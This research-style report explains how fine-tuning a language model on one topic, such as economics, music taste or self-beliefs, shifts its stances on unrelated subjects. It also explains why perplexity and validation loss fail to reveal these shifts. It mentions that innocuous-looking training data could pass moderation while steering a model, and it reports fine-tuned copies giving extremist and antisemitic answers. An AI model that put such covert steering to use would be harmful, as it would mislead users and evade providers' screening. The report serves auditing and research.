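# Testing whether fine-tuning has changed a language model's opinions on topics it was not trained on

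## What a stance is in a language model and how fine-tuning can change it

A large language model is a program that continues text. Developers train it by adjusting billions of numbers, called parameters, until its predictions fit an enormous body of writing. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen dataset, which companies use to give a general model the style or specialist knowledge a product needs. Fine-tuning on one subject can also change a model's opinions on others. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) found in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* that a model trained on answers about economics can change its opinions on crime and the environment. Checking a particular model for such changes requires asking it the same questions before and after fine-tuning and comparing the answers.

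### How a model produces an answer

Models work on tokens, which are chunks of text, often a whole word but sometimes part of a word or a punctuation mark. According to *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026), a model's vocabulary usually contains 50,000 to 200,000 tokens. Given the text so far, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. These probabilities form the next-token distribution. In Barolo's example, after the words "The study found that", a model might give 8% to "participants", 6% to "women", 5% to "men" and 3% to "students", with the rest spread thinly over thousands of other tokens.

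Inside the network each candidate token $v$ first gets an unrestricted score $z_v$, known as a logit. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p(v \mid \text{context}) = \frac{e^{z_v/\tau}}{\sum_u e^{z_u/\tau}}$$

The number $\tau$ is the temperature, which the user can usually set. A temperature of 1 leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. Lower values shift probability toward the most likely tokens, and higher values flatten the distribution.

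To write a reply, the software picks one token, appends it to the text and runs the model again, repeating this until an end marker appears. Taking the most probable token at every step gives the greedy answer, which in principle is the same every time. Drawing tokens at random according to their probabilities gives a sampled answer, and twenty sampled answers to a contested question may well disagree. "The model's answer" can therefore mean more than one thing, and anyone testing opinions has to decide whether to look at the probability distribution or at text drawn from it.

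### What fine-tuning changes

During the long first stage of training, the loss (the quantity that training reduces) depends on how much probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Supervised fine-tuning keeps this objective but trains the model on example conversations, each pairing a user's message with the reply the developer wants. Fine-tuning doesn't take many examples; Graham and colleagues used between 50 and 200 per dataset on GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model.

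Updating every parameter of a large model is expensive, so many people train a low-rank adapter instead. The original weights stay frozen. For a weight matrix $W$, the adapted model uses

$$W' = W + \gamma BA$$

where $B$ and $A$ are two thin matrices and $\gamma$ is a constant. A square matrix of 4,096 rows holds about 16.8 million numbers, while a rank-8 adapter for it holds 65,536. *LoRA* (2021), the paper that introduced the method, cut the number of trainable parameters in GPT-3 by a factor of up to 10,000. One might expect such a small addition to have a small effect. But the company Thinking Machines found, in *LoRA Without Regret*, that adapters learn as well as full fine-tuning does on small and medium-sized datasets. They are also convenient for the comparison at issue here, because switching the adapter off gives back exactly the model that existed before.

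In preference training, people or other models compare two or more replies to the same message and mark the best one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a separate reward model to predict those judgments, then adjust the language model to score well on it. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and adjusts the language model directly from the comparisons. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes supervised fine-tuning as updating the model per token, and preference training as updating it at the level of the whole response and also showing it what to avoid. The rankings alone can introduce opinions. Barolo notes that preference training tends to amplify an existing liberal lean, which reflects the assumptions of the people doing the rating.

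Why should any of this reach a subject that the data never mentions? The model has one set of parameters for all subjects, so a correction made for one prompt alters the computation for others. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), a paper on models that refuse too much, uses a formula from Ren and Sutherland that makes this explicit for a single small training step. Training on prompt $x$ with reply $y$ changes the log-probabilities at a different prompt $x'$ by approximately

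$$\Delta \log \pi(\cdot \mid x') \approx -\eta\, A(x')\, K(x', x)\, G(x, y)$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, or step size, and $G$ is the correction that the training example requires. $K$ measures how much the two prompts depend on the same parameters in the same way, and $A$ converts the resulting change in logits into a change in log-probabilities. If $K$ is near zero, training on one prompt has little effect on the model's response to the other. If $K$ is large, the training affects both responses, even if the prompts have no words in common.

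The formula covers only one training step and one predicted token. It is hard to predict from it which way an opinion will move after hundreds of steps, so for now researchers have to measure the direction. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) describes how ratings of political statements changed after training on sports preferences, with no clear reason for the particular changes.

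### What counts as a stance

In this report, a language model's stance is the side its answers tend to take on a contested question when it is asked repeatedly. A single reply is weak evidence of that tendency. *Rethinking stance detection* (2025) collects several older and broader definitions of the word. The linguists Biber and Finegan define stance as the expression in words and grammar of "attitudes, feelings, judgments, or commitment", while the philosopher Teller treats it as an attitude or commitment that is not simply the same as holding beliefs. The linguists' definition is the usable one for a language model because testers can observe what the model expresses.

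*Advising or Convincing?* (Pradhan, Fore and colleagues, 2026) also treats a stance as behaviour in its comparison of six models on 220 contested questions. It determines each model's position with a forced-choice question, which requires the model to pick one of the listed answers, and states that "position" means behaviour under that instrument, "not a belief". Other language models, called judge models, rate the stance of each reply from −4 for full support of one side to +4 for full support of the other. The judges are instructed not to infer any private belief or give credit for eloquence, confidence or factual accuracy. A position measured this way can still be reflected in a model's internal activations. In one model that followed users' political leanings almost perfectly, Pradhan and colleagues recovered its forced-choice side from those activations with 88% accuracy, against a baseline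 of 53%.

A stance differs from a factual belief because it answers a question that can't be settled by looking something up, such as whether fewer people should be in prison, rather than how many are there now. *Epistemic Stance Flexibility Probing* (2026) labels each sentence as a fact or report of other people's views, the author's own preference or value judgment, or filler. This works unless a reply argues through its choice of facts. Five true statements about reoffending can make a case for longer prison terms without any value judgment, which is a good reason to score the net support of the whole reply, as Pradhan and colleagues do. The training objective doesn't separate facts from opinions either. As Aboulalaâ (2026) writes in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, a high probability means "typical, not correct", and this applies to dates as well as views on prisons.

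Tone is easier to separate from stance, at least on the page. The RLHF textbook gives two replies to someone panicking about a presentation, one brusque and one kind, and both offer much the same advice, to practise a little and then rest. Switching from one reply to the other changes the tone, but training a model on a new tone can also change its stances. Graham and colleagues found that training on accurate food-safety answers, rewritten in the voice of a wellness magazine, was enough to make a model more credulous about health.

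Willingness to answer is another separate matter, and the one most likely to mislead a tester. Pradhan and colleagues had users state a leaning on a public-policy question and ask for help thinking it through. Meta's Muse Glimmer 30B and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 both reached no verdict in about 88% of their replies, so they look equally cautious by that measure. When forced to choose, however, Muse took a strong position on 73% of the questions and Sonnet on 4%. A refusal should therefore not count as a middle score. *Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?* (2025) grades texts from 1 to 5 and labels refusals separately. Otherwise, a model that had only stopped answering would seem to have become moderate.

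### The stance shift

A hypothetical company that sells accounting software fine-tunes a general model on a few hundred answers about pricing, cash flow and staffing costs. The result is a good business assistant, but customers also ask it about other topics, and someone at the company wonders whether the fine-tuning has changed its answers on criminal justice.

The model as it was just before this training is the starting model, $M_0$. The fine-tuned model is $M_1$. The company also needs a set $Q$ of held-out questions, meaning questions on topics that the fine-tuning data did not cover, and a rule that gives each answer a stance score $s$. For one question $q$, the stance shift is

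$$\Delta(q) = \bar{s}(q, M_1) - \bar{s}(q, M_0)$$

where the bar stands for the mean over repeated answers. Graham and colleagues use this form, with a judge model's score rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The shift for a topic is the average over its questions:

$$\bar{\Delta} = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q \in Q} \Delta(q)$$

If that average for a topic absent from the fine-tuning data differs from zero by more than chance would explain, the training has produced cross-topic spread.

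Other scores can be used in the same way. In *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) give a model six replies to an everyday situation and treat the reply with the highest length-adjusted log-likelihood as its choice, so the model does not need to generate text. Their score is the share of items on which the model chooses the reply matching a given belief, and the shift is that share after training minus the same model's share before training.

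Subtracting the score before training from the score afterwards matters because few models start out neutral. A model that favoured lenient sentencing strongly before training and mildly afterwards has moved towards severity, even though every answer still looks lenient. The comparison depends on keeping everything else the same, including the wording, temperature and scoring rule. A higher score must also mean a shift in the same direction on every question. Even then, an average can hide movement, since shifts of +0.3 on drug offences and −0.3 on policing average to zero, so the company should keep the individual values.

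Any training disturbs a model somewhat, so the company would also want a neutral control, a copy of the starting model fine-tuned in the same way on data without the stance under study. Wu and colleagues trained such copies on emotionally neutral replies and found that even this training raised how often the model chose one of the six beliefs they studied.

### Four readings of one question

Suppose one of the company's held-out questions is whether courts should send fewer people to prison for non-violent offences. Option A is yes and option B is no, and a positive written score means support for yes. The figures below are made up but plausible.

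| Reading | What the company does | Starting model | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | Runs a fixed passage about sentencing through the model | 9.2 | 9.1 |
| Refusal | Asks the question 20 times and counts refusals | 0 | 0 |
| Option probability | Lists A and B and reads the probability of A | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Written answer | Collects 20 open replies; a judge model scores them from −4 to +4 | +1.6 | +0.3 |

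Perplexity measures, roughly, how poorly a model predicts a text. It is the exponential of the average negative log-probability the model gives to each token. Here it has barely changed, but it doesn't measure which side the model would take. The refusal count doesn't reveal a change in stance either, because both models answer every time.

The option probability, which the company reads directly from the output distribution, has dropped by 0.20. The greedy answer is still A, so a tester who recorded only the top choice would report no change. A tester who sampled single-letter replies at temperature 1 would see B rise from about one reply in five to two in five.

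In the written answers, the starting model usually recommends community sentences. The fine-tuned model also mentions them, but then discusses what shoplifting costs a small retailer and makes no recommendation. The judge model's mean score falls by 1.3. This figure and the 0.20 are on different scales, so their sizes can't be compared, but both changes are in the same direction, which is about as much as one can expect from a single question. The company would need many more questions, and the neutral control, before it could say that its training had shifted the assistant's stance on criminal justice.

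### Who needs the comparison

Firms that adapt models have the clearest need to measure shifts in stance, because they may release a model with opinions they never chose. Graham and colleagues built a training set much like the invented company's, with 62 questions on business and finance. Training on it changed the model's answers on unrelated political topics, while its score on a standard mathematics test changed by no more than a percentage point. Graham and colleagues also warn that a customer of a fine-tuning service could write data that passes moderation and still steers the model. A provider that screens only the training file would not see how the data changes the model. Researchers need to measure shifts to work out which data causes them. Auditors do too, but they often have access only to the finished product, so they can measure its stance but can't compare it with the original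 model's.

Access to the starting model can also end. OpenAI is winding down the service described in its *Supervised fine-tuning* guide and has closed it to new users. According to the notice quoted in *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*, a post on its developer forum, existing customers can start training jobs until January 6, 2027, and their fine-tuned models will keep running until OpenAI retires the underlying models. A customer who wants a neutral control there has about a month left to train one. The before-and-after comparison will stay possible for longer, but the starting model's answers are worth saving while it is still available.

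## Experiments in which training on one topic moved opinions on others

The early evidence of cross-topic spread came from deliberately partisan data. In *How Susceptible are Large Language Models to Ideological Manipulation?*, Chen, He and colleagues (2024) trained models on partisan answers about one political subject and then asked them about others. Later experiments used much milder material, including advice on pricing and reactions to a late bus, and still found changes on topics far from the training data.

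### Partisan answers about one topic

Chen and colleagues built a dataset of about 6,000 questions on six topics: crime and guns, the economy, gender, immigration, race, and science. They started from Pew Research Center survey questions and had GPT-4 write more, with a left-leaning and a right-leaning answer to each. They then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-7B on about 1,000 answers at a time, all from one topic and with one political leaning. They filtered out training questions that also touched on any of the other five topics, so the crime set, for example, should not have included questions about crimes by immigrants.

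GPT-4 then labelled each test answer as left, neutral or right. The score for a topic is the share of right-leaning answers minus the share of left-leaning ones, so it runs from −1 to +1. On the economy, 87% of GPT-3.5's answers leaned left and 9% leaned right before training. After it was trained on right-leaning answers about crime and guns, 7% leaned left and 87% leaned right, which moved the score from −0.78 to +0.80. On science, the share of right-leaning answers rose from 5% to 55%.

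Training on one topic affected opinions on others less consistently in Llama-2-7B. Training it on right-leaning answers about immigration cut its share of right-leaning answers on crime and guns from 46% to 27%, and neutral answers made up most of the difference. Training on only a hundred left-leaning answers about gender moved its near-neutral score on immigration to about −0.7. A hundred right-leaning answers about gender hardly changed that score, but they did move the model's answers on race and the economy.

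The test prompt probably exaggerates all of these numbers, because it told the model to give an answer reflecting "a distinct political ideology". This strongly pushed a model that would normally hedge to pick a side. GPT-3.5's near-total reversal is a change in which side it picked under that instruction, and its ordinary replies may well have moved less. GPT-4 was also both the judge and the writer of the training answers, so it could have been recognising its own partisan phrases. Chen and colleagues checked this with a different judge, Claude 3 Sonnet, and the Political Compass, a public questionnaire of 62 propositions. GPT-3.5 still moved right by 0.63 to 0.89, depending on the training topic.

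### Neurons that the topics share

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models*, used the same six topics to look for the parts of the network that cause training on one topic to shift opinions on others. They tested four newer models, two from the Llama 3 family and two from Qwen2.5. A judge model scored each answer −1 for left or +1 for right, with no neutral option, and a topic's score is the average across its answers.

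Their method concerns neurons in the network's feed-forward layers. Each neuron outputs one number, its activation, for every token the model processes. For each topic, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of a model to the left and another to the right, ran both copies over the same text, and measured how differently neuron $i$ behaved:

$$d_i = \sqrt{\frac{1}{T}\sum_{j=1}^{T}\left(a_i^{\text{right}}(j) - a_i^{\text{left}}(j)\right)^2}$$

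Here $a_i(j)$ is the neuron's activation at token $j$ of an answer, and $T$ is the total number of answer tokens. With the paper's threshold, about 5% of neurons counted as political for any given topic. Most of these, 4.35% of all neurons, passed the threshold for all six topics, and the paper calls them general political neurons. The remaining 0.65% or so are topic-specific.

To test whether the neurons affect what a model writes, the researchers recorded the general neurons' activations in a right-trained copy and inserted them into the original model as it answered. Its answers moved to the right across the topics. Inserting the activations of topic-specific neurons mainly moved answers on the matching topic.

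They then repeated the right-leaning fine-tuning with the general neurons frozen, meaning that training could not change those neurons' output weights. They measured spread from a training topic $t$ as the root-mean-square change in score on the other five:

$$R_t = \sqrt{\frac{1}{5}\sum_{u \neq t}\left(S_u^{\text{after}} - S_u^{\text{before}}\right)^2}$$

Zhang and colleagues report that freezing reduced the spread by 20% on average, while the trained topic moved as much as before. The 20% appears to be an absolute drop, since the average of $R_t$ in Llama-3.1-8B fell from 0.63 to 0.42, about a third of the original spread. Freezing randomly chosen neurons did not reduce the spread.

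Shared neurons therefore carry some of the effect, but two thirds of it remained in that model, so training must also have produced it in other ways. The neurons may also not be strictly political. The score $d_i$ is not adjusted for how active a neuron normally is, so a neuron with large activations on every kind of text could pass the threshold on all six topics. The test prompt has the same weakness as the 2024 one, because it asks for an answer with "a leaning perspective".

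### Economics, business and HR advice

Training a model on right-wing answers would be expected to make it right-wing, so Graham and colleagues wanted datasets that a careful developer might approve. They wrote 200 technical economics questions and had Claude Opus 4 answer each from three perspectives: a market-oriented school of economics, a left-leaning school that stresses market failures, and a balanced textbook. On the best tax base, for example, the market-oriented answer favours taxing consumption, while the left-leaning answer favours taxing capital income and wealth. The instructions ruled out parties, politicians and culture-war subjects. The answers are all in dry academic prose, and an economist could defend any of them. The researchers then fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4.1 on each of the three sets.

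The test questions were open-ended and did not ask for a partisan reply. They covered ten ideological categories, including criminal justice, the environment, history before 1900 and cultural taste. Each copy answered every question five times, and a judge model scored the answers from 0 for strongly right-leaning to 1 for strongly left-leaning. The shift for a category is the topic average $\bar{\Delta}$ defined earlier, and a category counts as shifted when the 95% confidence interval for $\bar{\Delta}$ excludes zero. Negative numbers mean a move to the right, the opposite of the convention in the two earlier studies.

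| Training data for GPT-4.1 | Examples | Mean shift on other subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Right-leaning economics | 200 | −0.186 |
| Left-leaning economics | 200 | +0.168 |
| Right-leaning business advice | 62 | −0.135 |
| Left-leaning business advice | 62 | +0.131 |
| Workplace HR advice | 50 | +0.152 |

GPT-4.1's average score started at about 0.58, a little left of the midpoint. Training on the right-leaning economics set lowered it to roughly 0.4, and training on the left-leaning set raised it to between 0.7 and 0.8. Both sets shifted all ten categories, with the largest change on criminal justice, where the right-trained copy moved by −0.32. The two copies moved by about a quarter of a point on held-out economics questions, so a large part of the change carried over to subjects that the data never mentioned. These included everyday matters such as consumer preferences, where the right-trained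 copy moved by −0.18 and the left-trained copy by +0.16. On 46 questions about hobbies, games and practical skills, such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing, the shifts were only −0.02 and +0.05.

GPT-4.1 was also the judge, which is a reason to doubt its scores, but three other judge models agreed almost completely on which way the clearly shifted categories had moved, though less on how far. GPT-4o found a bigger effect from the left-leaning set and Claude Sonnet 5 a bigger one from the right-leaning set, so the small difference between −0.186 and +0.168 means very little. In a forced-choice version, which needed no judge, the starting model picked the left-coded option 70% of the time, the right-trained copy 42% and the left-trained copy 86%.

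The business answers cover topics like choosing between bonds and bank debt, yet they still produced about three quarters of the effect of the academic economics. The HR result is less surprising than it looks in the table, because that dataset includes advice on pronouns, return-to-office rules and why women leave a company, and it regularly explains individual complaints by structural causes. Many readers would recognise this advice as left-leaning, even though a company might adopt it simply as good practice.

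Graham and colleagues also trained one copy of the model on 100 short answers expressing a preference for country music, and another on answers to the same questions with a preference for pop, indie and hip-hop. Neither set contains political content. Averaged over the ten categories, the country-music copy moved by about −0.22 and the other by +0.15, similar to the shifts produced by the economics sets.

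All of these datasets came from a language model, so the spread might depend on some quirk of synthetic text. To check, Graham and colleagues also trained on explanatory pages from think tanks, without rewriting them. The shifts were smaller, −0.07 and +0.11, but went in the expected directions. This test is less strict because some of the pages cover immigration and gun policy, which the test questions also cover.

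### The balanced dataset

Training on the balanced economics answers also shifted GPT-4.1's opinions, by −0.05 on average, and the shift was detectable in all ten categories. Graham and colleagues interpret this as a sign that balanced economics still has right-leaning implications relative to the model's original opinions.

Their category figures allow another reading. Before training, the categories ranged from 0.54 for cultural taste to 0.65 for criminal justice. Adding each category's shift to its starting score puts all ten between 0.51 and 0.54 after training, and the categories that started furthest left moved most. The copy seems to have become more even-handed on everything, as one would expect if it had learned to give both sides from the economics answers and did the same elsewhere. This counts as a move to the right because the model started left of centre. On either reading,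 a company that trains on carefully balanced text can't assume that its model's stances will stay the same. The effect was much weaker with a balanced version of the business set, which shifted only one of the ten categories.

### Extreme answers

Graham and colleagues also wrote two sets of 85 provocative questions, one to probe for hard-right views and one for hard-left views. When asked an open question about Black people, the copy trained on right-leaning economics attributed remaining disparities mainly to skills and preferences and played down discrimination. When asked to make the best case for violent revolution, the left-trained copy argued that redistribution usually needs a credible threat of violence. Copies trained on other training sets gave credence to antisemitic conspiracy theories.

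On a scale from 0 to 1, extremity on the hard-right questions rose from 0.09 in the starting model to 0.28 after training on right-leaning economics and 0.65 after training on the country-music answers. But the copy trained on balanced economics also reached 0.28. The judge scored how firmly a reply resisted the question's premise, so a model that calmly sets out both sides of a racist claim gets a higher extremity score even if it hasn't moved to the right. Many of the prompts were also leading, and the revolution prompt explicitly requested the argument that the model gave. These answers show what the fine-tuned copies will produce under pressure, which matters to a company with a public chatbot, but they are poor evidence of the copies' usual stance.

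### A smaller model, and generic data in the mix

GPT-4.1 is an old, closed model, so it matters whether the effect appears in other models. Graham and colleagues repeated the training on Gemma-3 12B, an open-weight Google model, using low-rank adapters. The right-leaning economics set moved it by only −0.04 and the left-leaning set by +0.09. The balanced set moved it by −0.06, slightly further right than the right-leaning set did. That took it from 0.58 to 0.52, again close to the midpoint. Larger adapters and more passes over the data gave larger shifts, so lighter training may account for part of the gap between the two models. With only one model of each kind, nobody can say how much of the gap comes from size. Chen and colleagues suspected in 2024 that larger models are easier to move, but their largest model, GPT-3.5, also differed from the others in almost every other respect.

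A common precaution is to mix ordinary material into a narrow dataset. Graham and colleagues added 200 generic questions about programming, productivity and everyday tasks, with answers written by GPT-4.1, to each 200-example economics set. The left-leaning shift halved, to +0.10, but remained detectable in all ten categories. The right-leaning shift nearly vanished, at −0.02, and was detectable only for the environment and for science and technology. They suggest that dilution weakened the right-leaning shift more because it had to overcome GPT-4.1's existing leftward lean. That is plausible, and training on GPT-4.1's own answers may also have pulled the fine-tuned copy back towards the original model.

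Dilution had much less effect in the 2024 experiments. Chen and colleagues mixed 1,000 partisan answers about gender into 52,000 general instructions, about one in fifty, and Llama-2-7B's opinions on other topics still shifted substantially. Their data was more openly political and their test prompt required the model to take a side, so the two results don't really conflict. Together they suggest that no fixed ratio of generic data is safe for every dataset.

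### Beliefs about the self

Wu and colleagues studied more personal beliefs and controlled the training data more tightly. They started from Beck's cognitive model, the theory behind cognitive behavioural therapy. According to Beck, a person's core belief about themselves, such as "I am incapable", shapes their immediate thoughts, the rules they live by, how they cope, what they notice and how they explain events. If something similar held for a language model, training it only on the immediate thoughts should also change its answers about rules, coping, attention and explanations.

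The researchers studied six beliefs in three opposed pairs: worthless and worthy, unlovable and lovable, incapable and capable. For each belief, they collected about 343 short first-person reactions to everyday situations. The situations and questions were the same for all six beliefs, and only the replies differed. They trained a separate adapter for each belief on each of ten open-weight models with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters.

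The test has 96 situations, twelve at each of eight levels. For each situation, Wu and colleagues offer the model one reply per belief and read its choice from the log-likelihoods, as described earlier. One level matches the training data, and they had excluded two more in advance because the training questions partly overlapped with them, which leaves 60 situations at five untrained levels. The model picks one of six replies, so the beliefs' shares average 16.7% before training. After training on a belief, models chose it in 31% to 41% of these situations, a rise of 14 to 24 percentage points. The rise appeared in all ten models and at all five levels, and it was about as large as the rise at the trained level.

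The trained belief took between 46% and 52% of the choices on its own side. If training on "incapable" had only made the model gloomier in general, all three negative beliefs would have risen equally, and each would have taken a third of the negative choices. The exception was training on "unlovable", which raised "worthless" more. Clinicians who sorted the replies without seeing the key also confused those two beliefs more than any other negative pair.

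All 60 situations still concern the same belief, so they provide limited evidence about whether training on one topic changes opinions on others. They are further from the training data than a reworded question, but not as far as criminal justice is from tax policy. Wu and colleagues did find one effect on a clearly different subject. On factual questions that both versions could answer correctly, models trained on "incapable" chose "I don't know" about three to six times as often as models trained on "capable".

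### Why opinions on other topics move

Graham and colleagues do not identify the cause, and no experiment so far has settled it. General damage from fine-tuning can't explain why two copies trained on the same questions moved in opposite directions, or why answers to the hobby questions barely changed. Copied wording doesn't explain much either. None of the 576 test replies in the experiment by Wu and colleagues appeared in the training text, and the shift was still 15 points on the third of items that resembled that text least. The more plausible explanations are shared internal features, an inferred persona, and learned correlations between opinions.

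The explanation from shared features follows from the earlier point that a model uses one set of parameters for every subject. It predicts that a change in opinion will spread wherever two topics overlap inside the network, whether or not a person would see a connection. It also predicts that blocking the internal change should weaken the spread and that imitating it should reproduce the spread. The freezing and insertion experiments of Zhang and colleagues partly support this, as does a test by Wu and colleagues, who used only the 12 situations at the trained level to estimate the direction in which training had moved a model's activations. Adding that direction to the untrained model reproduced, at best, 30% to 60% of the shift at the other levels. The explanation is still weak as a way to forecast the effects of a new dataset, because Zhang and colleagues found their neurons only by first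 fine-tuning on all six topics.

Under the persona explanation, the model adjusts to the kind of speaker who would write the training answers, then answers other questions as that speaker would. Its opinions should therefore shift on any topic where such a speaker has recognisable views, even if some move left and others right. In a suggestive example, Graham and colleagues trained a copy of GPT-4.1 on the opinions of a snobbish lover of classical music, and it moved left on the environment and right on personal relationships. The explanation also implies that tone should matter. When the researchers rewrote the economics answers in a friendly assistant's tone and kept every argument, the average shift over the ten categories shrank from −0.20 to −0.13 for the right-wing answers and from +0.20 to +0.16 for the left-wing ones. The shift may also have shrunk simply because a tone closer to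 GPT-4.1's own leaves less for training to change.

The third explanation is that opinions spread because they appear together in the text that models learn from, whoever is speaking. Support for lower taxes often appears alongside support for longer prison sentences, so training that makes one more likely also makes the other more likely. If this is right, spread should be strong between polarised subjects, weak on subjects such as jigsaw puzzles, and the same whoever is speaking. The music results fit this well. Six models from different companies sorted the music answers and the forced-choice options into left and right without seeing the labels, and agreed with the researchers 92% of the time, so the association is evidently common in training text. When asked to choose between physical directions, the copies trained on right-leaning economics picked "right" and "starboard" more often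 than the starting model did, and the left-trained copies picked "left" more often. Choices between east and west did not change. An association between words seems a simpler explanation for this than a speaker who prefers those directions.

Most of the experiments can't separate these explanations, because all three predict that training on right-leaning economics will move answers on crime to the right. Locating the neurons doesn't separate them either, since a shared neuron could carry a persona or a correlation. Even the classical-music copy's results are ambiguous, because writing by and about lovers of classical music may combine concern for the environment with traditional views of relationships, in which case correlations would be enough to explain the results. A persona may be little more than a name for opinions that tend to occur together.

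Wu and colleagues separated the two explanations more clearly by presenting the same reactions either as the model's own replies or as the thoughts of someone called Sam. Sam's thoughts should have had little effect on the model's answers about itself if the model had to take on the speaker's identity, and the same effect as its own replies if only correlations between statements mattered. In Llama-3.1-8B, those answers shifted by 22.0 points with the model's own replies and 16.5 with Sam's thoughts, and two other models showed a similar gap. This evidence suggests that neither explanation is enough by itself, although the two presentations also differed in format. The models' judgements about Jordan, a person who never appeared in the training data, changed by similar amounts, so what they learned was not limited to one speaker.

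Which topics a tester should check depends on which explanation they accept. Someone who trusts personas or correlations would test opinions that usually go together with the trained ones. That would have worked for economics and crime, but it would have been little use in the sports-preference experiment described earlier, where political ratings moved for no clear reason. The shared-features explanation could fit that result, but only because it could fit almost any result when no one has measured the overlap before training.

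## Why perplexity and validation loss can stay flat while opinions change

After fine-tuning a model, developers usually check its perplexity on a fixed body of text and its loss on examples held back from training. Both figures are averages over every token, and in ordinary text very few tokens express an opinion. The opinion a model expresses on a question can therefore reverse while its perplexity barely changes.

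### What perplexity measures

To calculate perplexity, a tester runs an existing text through the model and records the probability it gave to each token that actually came next. The negative logarithm of that probability is the token's loss. It is zero when the model was certain of the right token, and it grows as the probability falls. For a text of $n$ tokens, the mean loss $L$ and the perplexity are

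$$L = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(x_i \mid x_{<i}), \qquad \mathrm{PPL} = e^{L}$$

where $x_{<i}$ stands for all the tokens before $x_i$. Fang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *What is Wrong with Perplexity for Long-context Language Modeling?*, give an equivalent definition, the inverse of the geometric mean of the token probabilities. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one eighth would have a perplexity of 8, the same as if it were choosing evenly among eight tokens at each step.

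Frederick Jelinek and colleagues introduced perplexity in 1977 for speech recognition, which is harder when many different words could come next. It later became a standard way to compare language models, partly because it needs no questions, answer key or judge. But a model may predict essays for and against shorter prison sentences equally well, whichever side it would take if a user asked.

### A worked example

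Suppose the test text has 100,000 tokens and the starting model's mean loss on it is 2.000, which gives a perplexity of 7.389. Only 200 of the tokens carry a stance, such as "fewer" in "courts should send fewer people to prison". Fine-tuning cuts the probability of each of these from 0.8 to 0.2 and leaves every other token's probability alone. The loss on each stance-bearing token rises by $\ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.386$, so the mean loss rises by

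$$\Delta L = \frac{200 \times 1.386}{100{,}000} \approx 0.0028$$

Perplexity rises by 0.28%, to about 7.410. Rounded to one decimal place, it is 7.4 both before and after fine-tuning. On the 200 tokens alone, perplexity would have risen from 1.25 to 5.

Even that tiny rise depends on all 200 tokens favouring the side the model is moving away from. If 100 of them name each side and fine-tuning swaps their probabilities, half fall from 0.8 to 0.2, the other half rise from 0.2 to 0.8, and perplexity does not change. A complete reversal of opinion can therefore leave perplexity unchanged on a text that gives both sides equal space. Even when all 200 tokens favour one side, the rise is cancelled if the other 99,800 tokens become just 0.28% more probable on average.

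In *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026) prove that perplexity can miss errors when a model repeats a string of zeros and ones. For a broad class of language models, if the model copies one endlessly extendable string with complete certainty, there are other strings that it copies wrongly even though its log-perplexity on them approaches zero as they get longer. In a test on Gemma 3 4B, one string was all zeros and the other was all zeros with a 1 at the end. As the strings grew, the model's chance of producing the final 1 collapsed, while its perplexities on the two strings drew closer together. Opinions aren't right or wrong in the way that copies are, but when a single "not" decides which side a long reply takes, its effect on perplexity is averaged over the whole reply in the same way.

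Perplexity has also stayed flat when a model's factual claims changed. In *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks*, Han, Nebelung and colleagues (2024) inserted false medical claims into a model by editing one layer. They found that the model repeated the claims in new contexts, although its perplexity was unchanged.

### Why validation loss is no better

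Validation loss is the same quantity $L$, calculated on examples from the fine-tuning dataset that the developer kept out of training. Developers use it to decide when to stop training. It normally falls while the model learns the general pattern of the data and starts to rise when the model memorises individual examples.

For the company with the accounting assistant, the held-back examples are more answers about pricing and cash flow. None of them mentions sentencing, so the average loss can't measure a change of opinion on that subject, however large. Rather than staying flat, the loss normally falls during fine-tuning, as the developer wants, whether or not the model's opinions on other topics are changing.

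It could still have been an indirect warning if models that learn their training data more thoroughly also change more on other matters. A comparison by Wu and colleagues counts against this. They presented the same sentences in four ways: as the model's own replies and as Sam's thoughts, both described earlier, as part of a thought record kept by the model, and as examples in a therapy worksheet. The table shows the average increase, in percentage points, in how often a model chose the trained belief at the questionnaire levels it was not trained on.

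| Presentation | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-4-E4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own replies | 22.0 | 19.2 | 18.9 |
| Sam's thoughts | 16.5 | 15.6 | 15.4 |
| Thought record | 13.8 | 12.8 | 11.9 |
| Therapy worksheet | 11.2 | 11.6 | 11.6 |

Validation loss fell by similar amounts for all four presentations, between 1.50 and 1.70 in Llama-3.1-8B, but in that model the belief spread about twice as much from the model's own replies as from the worksheet. Qwen3-8B learned the worksheet best, yet the belief spread least from it. This may be partly because loss also falls when a model learns layout and length, and a worksheet perhaps has more of that to learn. A developer can't tell from the loss curve how much of the drop comes from learning the format and how much from learning the belief.

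Wu and colleagues also ended training when validation loss stopped improving, and for each adapter they kept the version with the lowest loss. This is the usual precaution against overtraining, but the beliefs still spread in all ten models.

### Why perplexity can rise for harmless reasons

A rise in perplexity is also weak evidence that opinions have changed, because many unrelated changes can cause it. If the accounting assistant has learned to write "clients" instead of "customers", its perplexity will rise on any text that says "customers". A model trained to answer in bullet points will do worse at predicting paragraphs.

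In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) compared three chat models with the base models they were built from, all with about 7 billion parameters. For each token that a chat model wrote, they checked where the base model ranked it. Only 5% to 7% of tokens fell outside the base model's top three. Many of these were words that set a tone or organise a reply, such as "However" and "Here", but "Cannot" was also common, so some of the change concerned refusals. These models are old, and turning a base model into an assistant takes much more training than teaching an assistant about accounting, so the percentages won't carry over exactly.

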